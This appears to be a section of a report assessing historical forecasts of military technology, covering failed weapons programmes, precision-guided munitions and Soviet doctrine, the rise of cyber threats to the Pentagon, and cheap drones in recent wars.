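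Short-range skill may therefore give some hint of long-range skill. But Tetlock and colleagues say that their samples were small and their forecasters were rushed, and they deliberately chose questions about things that change slowly. It is easier to judge whether Pakistan or Ireland is more likely to test a nuclear bomb than to judge whether an untried kind of gun will ever work.

### Weapons that did not arrive on time

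Lists of missed technologies make forecasters look too cautious because they leave out an equally long list of weapons that experts expected but that arrived late, did much less than promised, or never existed.

Some early forecasts of missile defence were too optimistic. According to *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (2026), the Army's research director testified in 1961 that no competent technical person he knew questioned any part of Nike Zeus, a system of nuclear-armed interceptors. In 1966 the Army secretary said that engineers had solved all the major problems of its successor. The United States opened one site, in North Dakota, in 1975 and closed it within months because of its cost and doubts that it could stop a large attack. Kahn and Wiener had forecast inexpensive and reasonably effective missile defence by 2000, and Albright's judges rated this among the pair's four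 worst predictions.

Rival powers' weapons have also caused false alarms. In December 1958 the magazine Aviation Week reported that the Soviet Union was flying a nuclear-powered bomber, but the aircraft had ordinary jet engines. In 1977 George Keegan, who had just retired as head of US Air Force intelligence, warned that Moscow was close to a particle-beam weapon that could destroy missiles, citing a guarded site in Kazakhstan. Like the analysts of the missile gap, he had misread the purpose of a real installation. After the Cold War, American visitors learned that Soviet engineers had used the site to develop nuclear rocket engines.

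STAR21 overestimated progress on the electromagnetic gun, or rail gun, which uses electric current instead of explosives to fire a projectile at very high speed. In 2008 the Army scientists who reviewed STAR21 thought the gun was still about 20 years away, though they hoped for an artillery version by 2025 if trials succeeded. The Navy gave up on its version in 2021, after 15 years and about $500 million, because the barrels wore out quickly and the gun needed too much power. Japan has since test-fired a rail gun at sea, so the weapon may still arrive, several decades later than forecast.

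The Airborne Laser was a Boeing 747 with a laser meant to destroy missiles just after launch. Sheila Widnall, the Air Force secretary in the mid-1990s, suggested it might rank with the atomic bomb and the microchip. It shot down a target missile in a test in February 2010, but the programme ended within two years. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, objected that the aircraft would have had to circle inside enemy airspace to get within range. A forecast that such a laser would work could have scored well under Kott and Perconti's rule, even though the weapon was useless for its intended job.

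Lasers eventually became useful weapons at much shorter range. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* says that nobody has documented a laser destroying an enemy target in battle, but Israel announced in May 2025 that its lasers had shot down enemy drones in 2024. O'Hanlon's forecast in 2000 that ground and air forces would have no laser weapons by 2020 was roughly right about the date, though a forecast that they would never have them would have been wrong.

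Some advocates expected hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre, to transform warfare. Russia has used them against Ukraine, which has intercepted many. The rest have done little more damage than ordinary ballistic missiles. This is good evidence against the strongest claims, but it provides little evidence about the threat to aircraft carriers, because Ukraine has few large warships.

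The most expensive of these failures was Future Combat Systems, the US Army's plan for a family of light vehicles, drones and sensors joined by a network. The Army had spent about $18 billion by the time the Pentagon cancelled the program in 2009. Kott argues that forecasters in the 1990s should have seen that the technology was decades away. That is easier to say afterwards, but the Army didn't need a 20-year forecast to see the problem, because GAO had warned early on that most of the critical technologies were immature.

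The cost of a false alarm depends largely on how a government responds to it. The rail gun cost about $33 million a year, and the Navy learned that it didn't work before building ships around it. Future Combat Systems cost 36 times as much because the Army planned its brigades around technologies it didn't yet have. A ministry might hedge against an uncertain missile in much the same way as the Navy did, and one that never wastes money this way is probably trying too few things.

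*On Optimism About New Military Technologies* blames American optimism on habits of thought, competition between the armed services, and programme managers who exaggerate to win money. It cites Amara's law, that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The scoring studies support this only in part. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to be too pessimistic about dates as too optimistic, and Mullins found the same for long-range forecasts. STAR21, however, had many overestimates and hardly any underestimates, which may be because it was written to advise an organisation that wanted the weapons.

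The article recommends independent reviews, staged investment and experiments by local units. The independent reviews seem the most valuable, because the officials who assured Congress about missile defence were also responsible for building it.

### Forecasting what a weapon will do in battle

The Airborne Laser failed in its military effect, which most scoring studies hardly measure. In *Betting on blue*, a paper for the NATO Defense College, Connable (2026) argues that the alliance lacks both a sound forecasting method and adequate data on real battles, at least for land warfare. He writes that without a broad understanding of how land wars unfold, NATO may not be buying the best equipment even against Russia, the threat that worries it most.

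Connable runs the non-profit Battle Research Group and uses a new Ground Combat Database to show how evidence from many battles can inform purchases. He has an obvious stake in promoting such data, but his complaint fits the record. Kott and Perconti could score forecasts for 81 technologies because a tested system either exists or doesn't. Nobody has a comparable list of forecasts and outcomes for how much a new weapon would change casualties, the pace of an advance or what it takes to hold ground.

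A database of past battles can show how earlier weapons performed outside the best-known campaigns. This gives a forecaster a starting estimate for a weapon that no army has used, before the manufacturer supplies one. If a new anti-tank missile is said to make tanks obsolete, the useful comparison is with every earlier weapon said to do the same, including those that tank crews learned to defeat within a year or two.

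## Who foresaw precision-guided weapons?

By 1972 American aircraft could destroy a bridge with bombs that steered themselves, but Pentagon analysts took another 20 years to conclude that such weapons were changing warfare. In between, forecasts about them came from Soviet officers, a Pentagon planning study, the CIA and the Office of Net Assessment. Enough of those forecasts are now public to compare them.

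### The weapons, 1972–1991

From 1965 American pilots flew more than 800 sorties against the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam without bringing it down. On 13 May 1972, 14 F-4 fighters broke one of its spans, mainly with laser-guided bombs. A crew shone a laser at the target, a sensor in the bomb's nose detected the reflected light, and the fins steered the bomb towards it. The guidance kit fitted ordinary bombs, so the Air Force could use it without changing its aircraft or doctrine. In the year from February 1972 American crews dropped about 10,500 of these bombs in South-East Asia, and nearly half hit their targets directly.

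In October 1973 Egyptian infantry crossed the Suez Canal with large numbers of Sagger anti-tank missiles, which operators steered by sending signals down a thin wire. Israeli tanks counter-attacked with little infantry or artillery and suffered heavy losses. According to a 1975 RAND paper, the Sagger took 25 seconds to reach its full range of 3,000 metres. Alert tank crews therefore had time to find cover, and Israeli units soon learned to fire at the operators as well. Israeli intelligence had known about the missile before the war, so the surprise was mostly how many the Egyptians had and how they used them.

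James Digby of RAND was one of the first to forecast the effects of precision-guided weapons. In *The Technology of Precision Guidance* (Digby, 1975), he expected them to speed up war and make NATO and smaller states easier to defend. In a companion paper, *Precision-Guided Weapons* (Digby, 1975), he added that armies would use up their stocks faster and that agreements to limit tanks, fighters and carriers would become more likely. He was right about the stocks. A 1990 treaty did limit tanks and combat aircraft in Europe, but the end of the Cold War explains it better than guided weapons do. His forecast about smaller states has a mixed record, since guided weapons helped Ukraine resist Russia but also helped the United States destroy much of Iraq's army.

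Meanwhile, two Pentagon agencies, DARPA and the Defense Nuclear Agency, ran a more ambitious study, the Long Range Research and Development Planning Program, from 1973 to 1975. They wanted to give the president a way to respond to a limited Soviet attack without a large nuclear strike. Albert Wohlstetter, a former RAND strategist, led the study's panel on strategic choices. The study concluded that non-nuclear weapons that landed almost exactly on target might be feasible, and might take over some of the tasks then assigned to nuclear ones.

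The amount of explosive needed to destroy a hard target grows roughly with the cube of the distance by which the weapon misses. If half a tonne of explosive can destroy a bunker from 10 metres away, a weapon that lands 100 metres away needs 1,000 (10³) times as much. That is 500 tonnes, the yield of a small nuclear weapon. With a tenfold gain in accuracy, a conventional weapon could therefore destroy a bunker that would otherwise require a nuclear one.

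Tank columns were harder to hit because they move and spread out over many kilometres. In 1978 DARPA combined its work on this problem in a project called Assault Breaker. An airborne radar would find Soviet reinforcements far behind the front, and a missile would fly to them and release small guided weapons, each of which would home in on a tank. In a test in New Mexico in late 1982, five of these weapons hit five stationary tanks. The Army and Air Force never fielded the whole system, but they developed the radar aircraft and the missile separately and used both in the 1991 Gulf War.

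In the 1991 Gulf War, guided weapons made up only about 8 per cent of the munitions that American aircraft used, despite their prominence on television. The share rose to about 30 per cent over Kosovo in 1999, nearly 60 per cent in Afghanistan in 2001–02 and about two-thirds in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

### How Soviet officers reasoned

Nikolai Ogarkov became chief of the Soviet General Staff in 1977. *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs*, from the Washington think tank CSBA, dates Soviet discussion of a new revolution in warfare to the mid-1970s. Soviet theorists already counted two such revolutions in the twentieth century, one based on tanks and aircraft and the other on nuclear missiles.

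The 1973 war helped start the discussion. Farley's *Revolution in Military Affairs and Network Centric Warfare* (2010) explains that Soviet analysts saw that long-range guided weapons would let both attacker and defender strike deep in the other's rear. His *Sunday Book Review* (2010) contrasts this with the first American response, which was to buy more guided weapons and adopt a new defensive doctrine.

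The Soviet army had a particular reason to worry about guided weapons. It planned to attack Western Europe in waves, keeping the later ones dispersed in the rear, where they made poor nuclear targets, until they engaged NATO's troops. American and NATO planners intended to destroy those later waves with guided weapons before they reached the front.

Dima Adamsky, an Israeli scholar of strategy, reconstructs the Soviet General Staff's reasoning in *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution*, a chapter of his book on military innovation. If sensors could find a division on the march and accurate weapons could reach it quickly, a conventional strike would do nearly as much as a small nuclear one. By the early 1980s Soviet planners thought neither side could destroy the other's nuclear forces in a first strike, so a nuclear war would be catastrophic for both and commanders would have good reason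 to fight with conventional weapons alone. In May 1984 Ogarkov told the army's newspaper that the new weapons would make conventional forces at least ten times as destructive and bring their effect close to that of weapons of mass destruction.

The argument depended on speed as well as accuracy. Suppose a column is moving at 20 kilometres an hour and a report of its position takes an hour to reach a missile battery. The column may be 20 kilometres away by then, and an accurate missile will hit an empty road. If the report takes three minutes, the column has moved one kilometre, and a weapon that searches for its own target may still find it. Soviet officers therefore wanted to join sensors, headquarters and weapons in a single system, which they called a reconnaissance-strike complex.

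They also tested the idea. Large exercises in 1980 and 1981 raised the possibility of a major war without nuclear weapons, and in 1983 the General Staff wrote its first concept for such a war. That year's exercises assumed that both sides had guided weapons.

Much Soviet thinking about precision-guided weapons came from reading about the United States. From 1978, Soviet military journals published many articles on American sensors and missiles. That year, Soviet military intelligence also warned that NATO might be about to achieve a technological surprise. Soviet analysts overestimated experimental American projects such as Assault Breaker. The Soviet military dictionary listed "reconnaissance-strike complex" as a foreign term, although American specialists thought the idea was purely Soviet.

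### Why the theory came before the weapons

Soviet officers were well placed to theorise about precision-guided weapons. Thousands of people in the military academies and the General Staff worked on the future of war, and they already had a 1930s theory of "deep operations" for striking an enemy throughout its depth. They also had to imagine being attacked with these weapons. The Americans building them were focused on the more immediate problem of stopping tanks, and mostly saw the new weapons as better versions of those they already had.

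Soviet theorists could describe a reconnaissance-strike complex, but building one required a large supply of good microelectronics, which Soviet industry could not provide. Ogarkov wrote in the mid-1980s that too few of the new weapons were available to start a new stage in the development of Soviet forces.

Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov lost political support after he opposed the invasion of Afghanistan and quarrelled with the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, over military procurement. He was removed from his post in September 1984. Mikhail Gorbachev's government later lacked the money and the will to rebuild the army around expensive electronics. In Afghanistan, Soviet forces linked their sensors and weapons in a few local operations but could not do so across the country.

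The Soviet forecast was badly wrong about the Soviet Union itself. Soviet theorists assumed that both sides would acquire precision-guided weapons at about the same rate, so the side with the better concept would win. The Soviets had the better concept for about a decade but gained little from it.

### What American intelligence did with the Soviet debate

The CIA followed the discussion closely. Adamsky notes in *The Impact of Cultural Factors on the US Revolution in Military Affairs*, another chapter of his book, that in 1974 the agency translated and circulated a major Soviet work with "revolution in military affairs" in its title. Air & Space Forces Magazine must therefore be wrong to credit Ogarkov with inventing the phrase in 1982. By the early 1980s CIA analysts had correctly described the parts of a reconnaissance-strike complex, and they knew that Soviet officers thought accurate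 conventional munitions were approaching the potential of nuclear ones.

When American intelligence forecast Soviet military power for the 1980s, it expected new technologies to bring only "evolutionary improvements in individual systems". It did not expect any combination of them to revolutionise warfare in the foreseeable future.

Adamsky treats this as a serious failure of understanding, which is only partly fair. The forecast was right about what the Soviet Union would field in the 1980s. The mistake was to apply it to warfare in general, because the United States had much better electronics and could do what Soviet officers were only describing. Few CIA analysts were in a position to notice this, since their job was to study the Soviet side.

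### The 1992 assessment

The Office of Net Assessment was responsible for comparing the two sides, but it was slow to draw the same conclusion. It noticed the Soviet writings in the mid-to-late 1970s. Marshall recalls in the foreword to *The Military-Technical Revolution* (Krepinevich, 2002) that the Soviets seemed very concerned, so his staff recommended investing more in the weapons that worried them. Adamsky criticises other Pentagon officials for the same reasoning, which treated the Soviet theory only as a sign of anxiety.

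The office's view changed in the late 1980s. The Commission on Integrated Long-Term Strategy, a government body led by Wohlstetter and the Pentagon official Fred Iklé, set up a working group under Marshall and the economist Charles Wolf. The group found that Soviet theorists had much the same list of important technologies as the Americans but had thought harder about the consequences. The commission's technology group spent more than a year on *Technology for National Security* (1988), which covered non-nuclear munitions, cruise missiles and stealth.

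Around the start of 1991 Marshall asked Andrew Krepinevich, an Army officer on his staff, to work out whether the Soviets were right. Marshall sent the result to the defence secretary in July 1992. Krepinevich took the term "military-technical revolution", the reconnaissance-strike complex, and a forecast that lasers, robots and particle beams would follow in a second stage from Soviet writing. He also warned that Americans had to think the matter through before accepting Soviet premises.

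Krepinevich argued that a military revolution needs new technology, weapons that use it, new ways of fighting and new organisations. Britain pioneered tank warfare and produced some of its best theorists, but it never reorganised its army to use their ideas. Krepinevich thought the United States was in a position like that of the early 1920s, with the main changes still 10 to 20 or more years away. Armies that made those changes could become ten times as effective.

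| What Krepinevich expected in 1992 | What happened |
|---|---|
| **Guided weapons linked to sensors become central to war** | Right, and roughly on time for American forces |
| **War becomes a contest between "hiders" and "finders"** | Right, most visibly in Ukraine |
| **Weaker enemies hide among civilians and turn to insurgency** | Right, in Iraq after 2003 |
| **Small, numerous satellites replace large ones** | Partly right, but about 30 years later |
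| **Tanks, manned aircraft and carriers become less central** | Late at best, since American forces still rely on all of them |
| **Japan and Germany lead the list of possible competitors** | Wrong, since both stayed allies, and China became the main rival |

He did name China, as a state that might compete fully within 20 years, but in the same breath as France and Russia.

The most damaging idea in the 1992 assessment may have been that future weapons would give up some physical protection to become more mobile. The Army later made the same trade-off in Future Combat Systems, its cancelled family of light, networked vehicles, while roadside bombs in Iraq were showing how much soldiers still needed armour. There is no proof that the assessment led to the programme, and Krepinevich had listed several reasons why armies would still need armoured vehicles.

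The timing is also hard to score. By the mid-1990s the office was working on the hypothesis that a military revolution would come over the next 20 to 50 years, instead of 10 to 20. Together, the two ranges run from 2002 to the 2040s, a period so long that such a change was almost certain to happen within it.

Krepinevich wanted experiments, small purchases of new equipment and career paths for innovative officers, and saw no need for major changes in defence policy in the near term. Within about a year the Pentagon had five task forces studying the subject, and in its 1997 defence review it accepted that a revolution was under way. But Colin Gray, the strategist who doubted all long-range prediction, observed that enthusiasts for technology took over the idea once it became popular. Marshall and Krepinevich had seen this danger and tried to play down the technology by replacing "military-technical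 revolution" with "revolution in military affairs", another Soviet phrase, but the change had little effect.

### Inventing, understanding and adopting

Adamsky's comparison in *The Culture of Military Innovation* also includes Israel, which used the new weapons in battle before it had a theory of them. On 9 June 1982, Israeli forces used drones, decoys and guided missiles to destroy most of Syria's anti-aircraft batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley in a few hours. American crews had dropped laser-guided bombs a decade earlier, but Israel was the first to use sensors and guided weapons together on this scale.

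| | Built the weapons | Described the change | Used them in battle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | From the 1960s | About 1988–1992 | 1972, and as a linked system in 1991 |
| **Soviet Union** | In part | Mid-1970s to 1984 | On a small scale in Afghanistan |
| **Israel** | From the 1970s | Last of the three | 1982 |

Adamsky attributes the differences to culture. In his account, Soviet officers tended to start from theory and the whole picture, while Americans saw security as a series of engineering problems. This is plausible, but it is hard to tell from only three countries which cultural trait mattered. Their circumstances also explain a good deal. The Soviet army was the target of the new weapons, the United States had the electronics, and Israel needed to solve a particular problem with Syrian missiles.

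The comparison is still useful to forecasters because it shows that a country's military writing is a poor guide to its future arsenal. Soviet journals in 1983 would have badly misled an American who read them as a list of coming Soviet weapons, but their analysis of what American weapons could do was ahead of most of the Pentagon's thinking.

### Scoring the forecasters

None of the forecasters passed every part of the four-part test in full.

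| | Technology | Timing | Military effect | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US technology intelligence** | Yes | Expected no revolution soon | Reported the Soviet view but discounted it | Some extra investment, to worry Moscow |
| **Soviet General Staff** | Yes | Loosely | Yes | Exercises and doctrine, but few weapons |
| **Research planning, 1973–82** | Yes | No firm date | In part | Yes, money for sensors and missiles |
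| **Net assessment, 1992** | Yes | 10–20 years or longer | Yes, with errors | Studies and some experiments |
| **Scenarios** | No | No | Identified the problem to solve | Helped to direct the money |

Research planners did best at acting on their forecasts, which is where forecasters most often fail. William Perry, who ran Pentagon research, said in 1978 that precision-guided weapons had "the potential for revolutionizing warfare". He wanted to use them so that the United States would not have to match the Soviet Union tank for tank, and he had a budget to pursue that aim. But Perry and his engineers concentrated on the weapons themselves, and most of the officers who received them fitted them into existing plans.

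Engineers worked out what to build from the scenario of Soviet armies advancing through Germany, even though it didn't name any technology. The precision-guided weapons they built later proved effective in the Iraqi desert, against an enemy the scenario did not include.

Net assessment has the strongest reputation of the four approaches here, partly because former staff have told the story. In *The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust*, published in Foreign Affairs, Krepinevich credits the office with bringing together the 1988 commission, which he says anticipated the change seen in the Gulf War by three years. Marshall writes in his own foreword that Iklé and Wohlstetter led the commission and that he co-chaired one of its groups. The commission was describing equipment that the Pentagon already owned or was developing. By 1988 the F-117 stealth aircraft had been in service for five years,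 laser-guided bombs had been in use for two decades, and Soviet officers had been publishing on the subject for years.

The evidence is even clearer for 1992, when Marshall's office was interpreting a change already under way, using a theory it had borrowed. In his covering memo to the secretary in the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *The Military-Technical Revolution* (1992), Marshall wrote that "Desert Storm had a major role in creating this consensus". Krepinevich traced the revolution to the invention of the transistor.

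Krepinevich's analysis of the Gulf War was valuable because an easy victory could have persuaded the Pentagon that there was little left to gain. He pointed out that the United States had taken nearly six months to connect its systems and had used only a fraction of their potential. He also expected other countries to study Iraq's defeat and look for countermeasures.

The sources also overlapped more than the table shows. Wohlstetter led a panel of the planning study in the 1970s and co-chaired the commission in the 1980s, and he and Marshall, who ran the net assessment office, were close friends from their years at RAND. The agreement between the planning study and the net assessment office is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the two had been independent.

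## Who foresaw what the internet would mean for security?

The Pentagon's research agency ARPA, now called DARPA, funded the ARPANET, the network that grew into the internet. In 1969 it linked computers at four sites in California and Utah. American commanders still took almost 30 years to accept that an enemy could attack them through computer networks.

Many people foresaw that computers would be linked. Fewer expected hundreds of millions of ordinary people to use these networks, and fewer still saw that armies, banks and power companies would come to rely on them, giving an enemy something to attack.

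### Licklider and the ARPANET

J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who became head of ARPA's computing office in October 1962, came closest to foreseeing the technology and its spread. According to Living Internet's *J.C.R. Licklider And The Universal Network*, his job included connecting the military's main computers at the Pentagon, the air-defence bunker in Colorado and the bomber force's headquarters. His own idea was much larger. In April 1963, in *Memorandum For Members and Affiliates of the Intergalactic Computer Network* (Licklider 1963), he wrote to researchers about a meeting he had to postpone because his office had just received an urgent task.

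History of Computer Communications' *Networking* explains that Licklider chose to spend his resources on time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once, and left connecting the computers for later. His successors built the ARPANET, mostly so that researchers could share expensive machines. In 1968 Licklider and a colleague, Robert Taylor, predicted that within a few years people would communicate better through a machine than face to face. *MIT and the Galactic Network* credits him with predicting millions of users by 2000. There were about 400 million, so if that account is right, even Licklider may have underestimated how many people would use the network.

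Licklider wrote mainly about what people could do with linked computers, and much less about what an enemy could do to them. Paul Baran, an engineer at RAND, planned for an enemy attack, and in August 1964 he published a design for a network with no centre, which encrypted its messages and could keep working after a nuclear attack. The Air Force wanted it, but the telephone company AT&T thought it wouldn't work, and Baran himself advised dropping the plan when the Pentagon proposed to give the job to an agency he thought unfit for it. The ARPANET moved data in a similar way, but without the encryption.

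### What the official forecasts said

A month after Baran's design came out, RAND published Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), the Delphi study that Mullins later scored. It drew on 82 experts, 35 of them from RAND. The science panel expected "a central data storage facility with wide access", and the facility's place in the panel's ranking implies a date between 1975 and 1983. The automation panel expected that in the middle or late 1970s shops would be linked directly to banks, and libraries would look up and copy material automatically.

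These are recognisable pieces of the internet, but the weapons panel's final list of 32 future systems includes no attack on a computer. Gordon and Helmer also searched the other panels' forecasts for military uses. They found one for contraceptives, which an attacker might slip into an enemy's water supply, and one for control of gravity, but listed none for the data store or the bank links. They had warned that a study like theirs "cannot hope to uncover the unexpected", though the experts had described much of the technology and missed its military use.

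The Air Force has commissioned large technology forecasts at intervals since 1945. Project Forecast, in 1963–64, helped make the case for the big fan engines of the C-5 transport, and a successor in 1986 also focused on things the service might buy. Neither is known for treating civilian networks as a source of danger. In November 1994 the Air Force secretary, Sheila Widnall, asked for a new study, "a truly independent futuristic view", as quoted in the Air Force Historical Foundation's *New World Vistas*.

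The USAF Scientific Advisory Board's *New World Vistas* (1995) looked three decades ahead. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's summary, the board expected fighting to move into space and "perhaps into cyberspace", and military and commercial communications to become "intimately intertwined". It was right about communications, and that forecast mattered more, because an air force that shares networks with commercial users is exposed to the same weaknesses.

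The first Global Trends report, Global Trends 2010, had a limited release in February 1997 and a public edition that November. It expected that by 2010 most countries would be able to afford a connection to the "global information infrastructure" and governments would have "less and less capacity" to control the flow of information. The first prediction was right and the second partly right, since China has kept a good deal of control. The report named terrorism and chemical and biological weapons as ways weaker enemies might get round American military strength, but left out computer networks. It also said it was not meant to "forecast" surprises, because sharp breaks with the past are rare. Three years later the National Intelligence Council gave information technology "much greater influence than portrayed in GT 2010".

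### The people who saw the danger

Time-sharing, which let many people use one computer, created the security problem before there was a network. A user without a security clearance might reach another user's secrets. Willis Ware, a computer engineer at RAND, raised this publicly in 1967 and then led a task force on it for the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside advisers to the Pentagon. In February 1970 the task force concluded that nobody could yet secure a system that uncleared people used from unprotected terminals over unprotected lines. The ARPANET then had a handful of sites, but the description closely fits the later internet.

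The Pentagon kept the Ware report classified until 1975. ARPANET's managers put off security because getting the network to work was hard enough. The Pentagon did pay for research on secure operating systems, and in 1983 it published criteria for rating them. Manufacturers could take years to earn a rating, and by then customers, including the armed forces, often preferred newer and cheaper products.

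The film *WarGames* (1983), in which a teenager nearly starts a nuclear war by dialling into a military computer, may have had more effect. Ware had advised the screenwriters. President Reagan saw the film and asked his senior general whether such a thing could happen, and the general later gave him a worrying answer. In 1984 Reagan gave the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, a leading role in protecting government computers. Congress disliked giving a spy agency power over civilian systems and took some of that power away in 1987.

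In 1993 John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt published *Cyberwar is Coming!* at RAND. They used "cyberwar" for fighting between armies in which each side tries to know more than the other and to disrupt its communications. They used "netwar" for struggles over what a whole society believes, which might involve governments or small groups. Netwar has come to seem more prescient over time, since it describes the foreign propaganda campaigns that later appeared on social media. They mainly advised armies to become less hierarchical. The Pentagon was more interested in the promise that better information would win battles, which became central to American doctrine in the 1990s.

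That doctrine worried the Defense Science Board, whose run of warnings apparently began with *Information Architecture for the Battlefield* (1994). Two years later, Andrews (1996) complained in *Report of the Defense Science Board Task Force on Information Warfare-Defense* that this was the third year in a row the board had made similar recommendations. The armed forces depended more and more on networks and assumed that these would always be available, which he called "a recipe for a national security disaster". Ware, whose own report had appeared 26 years earlier, was a member of the task force.

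Andrews supported the argument with tests by the Pentagon's information systems agency, which had attacked 26,170 of the department's unclassified computers with hackers' tools. The agency could get into 3.6 per cent of them easily by the "front door", and into 86 per cent by exploiting the trust between machines on shared networks. Administrators and users failed to notice 98 per cent of the intrusions and reported only 5 per cent of those they did notice, so one intrusion in a thousand was reported. The agency had recorded 210 real intrusions in 1995, and Andrews suggested that the true number might be as high as 200,000. This assumes that real intruders were as hard to spot as the testers.

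His task force rejected press stories that a few hackers could cripple the country, because an attacker would need detailed knowledge of hundreds of systems to cause a planned national breakdown. It judged that the risk of such an attack would be low for about a decade. This was a good forecast, since no such attack had come by 2006, while theft and spying through networks had become routine. The task force asked for more than 50 actions costing about $3 billion over five years.

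| | Technology | Timing | Military effect | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Licklider, 1960s** | Yes | Roughly | Hardly | Yes, ARPA built a network |
| **Gordon and Helmer, 1964** | In pieces | Roughly | No | None known |
| **Ware, 1970** | Yes | Already a problem | Yes | Research and standards with few buyers |
| **Arquilla and Ronfeldt, 1993** | Yes | No date | Yes, in broad terms | Some influence on doctrine |
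| **USAF Scientific Advisory Board, 1995** | Yes | Within 30 years | Loosely | None known |
| **Andrews, 1996** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partial, after an exercise and a real intrusion |
| **Global Trends, 1997** | Yes | By 2010 | No | None known |

### Eligible Receiver

*Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) describes an exercise of that name that the Joint Chiefs of Staff ran in June 1997. An NSA "red team" played hackers working for North Korea, Iran and Cuba, who wanted to force Washington to change its policies. Using ordinary equipment and tools that anyone could find on the internet, the team broke into military networks and seriously disrupted commanders' ability to direct their forces. One of its leaders said that it had the defenders "on the run" by the third day and had done only about 30 per cent of what it could have.

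Accounts differ on how much of the exercise was real. Martelle writes that the red team showed it could compromise civilian infrastructure, but Security Magazine's *Four Days in June* describes the attacks on power grids and emergency telephone lines in eight cities as a tabletop game. The intrusion into US Pacific Command's computers was real. The exercise is therefore strong evidence about military networks in 1997 and much weaker evidence that hackers could have shut down a city's infrastructure. The Pentagon has released only part of the record, and members of the red team have led the campaign to release the rest.

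A senior defence official, quoted by the National Security Archive, called the exercise the "most interesting, informative, and challenging" in a long time. Department of Defense slides list more red team work in commanders' exercises among the next steps. In February 1998, intruders broke into Pentagon computers while American forces were preparing for possible strikes on Iraq. Officials suspected Iraq, but the intruders were two Californian teenagers and a young Israeli. According to Joint Chiefs of Staff slides, the episode, known as Solar Sunrise, "confirmed" the exercise's findings, and there was still no effective warning system.

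In December 1998 the Pentagon created a joint task force to defend its networks, with a commander who reported to the deputy defence secretary. After several reorganisations it became part of today's US Cyber Command. Martelle says the exercise led directly to the task force's creation, although Solar Sunrise must have helped.

The Pentagon had already tested its networks on a much larger scale, but the results had not had the same effect. The figure of 86 per cent for unclassified computers was alarming, but no particular general had to answer for it. Eligible Receiver probably persuaded people whom three years of reports had not because a named command lost the use of systems it needed during a mock crisis, and officers had to decide who was in charge of responding.

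The new task force settled who was responsible for defending military networks but didn't make them safe. The Defense Science Board's *Defensive Information Operations* (2001) concluded that the department "cannot today defend itself" against such an attack by a sophisticated state. Few people heard about the exercise because it was secret. The public edition of Global Trends came out five months after the exercise with its judgements unchanged.

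### A technology with no rival behind it

Technology intelligence units look for rivals' programmes, but universities, telephone companies and software firms built the internet in the open, mostly in the United States. Andrews called American vulnerability "largely a self-created problem" and noted that American industry had sold around the world much of the technology an attacker would need. He also found the subject "particularly troublesome" for the intelligence agencies. A hacking unit needs only computers and a connection, like any office, so it has no test range to photograph.

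The armed forces came to depend on a civilian network without anyone deciding that they should. Thousands of programme managers each connected one system because it saved money or worked better, and each connection added a small risk. Suppose 100 computers share a network and each has a 3.6 per cent chance of being open to a direct break-in, the rate in the Pentagon's tests. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one is open is 1 − 0.964¹⁰⁰, or about 97 per cent. Every manager could truthfully report that his own machine was probably safe, but an intruder who found an open one could use the trusted connections between machines to reach the others.

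Net assessment is better suited to this kind of problem because it compares what each side depends on. The Defense Science Board's 1994 study recommended a net assessment of information warfare, but in 1996 Andrews had to ask for it to cover the weaknesses of America's own military and national networks. His task force had heard that the telephone, power and transport systems serving one key American port each had points of failure, and that attacks on them would delay troop departures. Analysts who began with foreign forces would have had little reason to look at that port.

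Horizon scanners might have noticed the internet's growth, which was already conspicuous by 1995, but they would still have needed an official with the power to act on it. Private companies owned most of the networks, and the Pentagon could not tell them what to build. Other parts of the government were adding to the exposure to attack. In 1996 the federal energy regulator ordered electric utilities to set up a shared information system that ran over the internet.

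## Who foresaw cheap drones?

Cheap drones, like the internet, developed in a civilian market that defence ministries did not control. Planners had expected unmanned aircraft for decades and were mostly right about the large, expensive ones. Very few armed forces were ready for millions of small ones that cost a few hundred dollars each.

### Large drones

By the mid-1930s, British gunners were using a radio-controlled biplane, the Queen Bee, for target practice. During the Vietnam War, the United States flew unmanned reconnaissance jets on more than 3,000 missions. In the Bekaa Valley in 1982, Israeli drones sent back live video of Syrian missile batteries, while decoys prompted the crews to switch on their radars. The US Navy bought an Israeli-designed drone a few years later. The American Predator first flew in 1994 and was firing missiles in Afghanistan by late 2001.

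American planners foresaw most of this, though they were too optimistic about dates. In 2000 Congress set a goal that a third of deep-strike aircraft should be unmanned by 2010, and the Pentagon missed it by a wide margin. From 2001 the Pentagon published a drone roadmap every few years. The 2005 edition ranked drones on a ten-step scale of autonomy, with "fully autonomous swarms" at the top.

For large drones, these forecasts came close to passing the four-part test, because funding followed. The Predator did long-range reconnaissance, which air forces already did, and a service could buy and maintain it much like any other aircraft. But the roadmaps were plans for American drones, and they contained much less about what an enemy might do with its own.

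### Small drones in battle

The first clear battlefield warning came from eastern Ukraine, where Russian forces flew small drones in pairs to find Ukrainian units, then passed the positions to artillery that fired for about three minutes. The whole process took around 15 minutes, according to 2015 reports collected in the National Academies' *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (CUAS) Capability for Battalion-and-Below Operations* (2018), a study for the US Army.

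Islamic State, which had no air force, bought ordinary camera quadcopters and assembled larger drones from commercial parts. On 2 October 2016, a bomb hidden in one of its drones killed two Kurdish soldiers and wounded two French ones near Mosul. During the battle for the city, the group's fighters dropped grenades from quadcopters. In May 2017 General Raymond Thomas, who led US Special Operations Command, recalled a day when about 70 drones appeared and the Iraqi advance nearly stopped.

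In autumn 2020 Azerbaijan beat Armenian forces in a 44-day war over Nagorno-Karabakh, using Turkish armed drones and Israeli loitering munitions. It also flew old unpiloted biplanes over Armenian lines so that air-defence crews would reveal their positions by firing. The drones and munitions cost far more than a quadcopter, and many analysts partly blamed the defeat on Armenia's outdated air defences. That explanation had some truth, and it made the war easier for better-equipped armies to discount.

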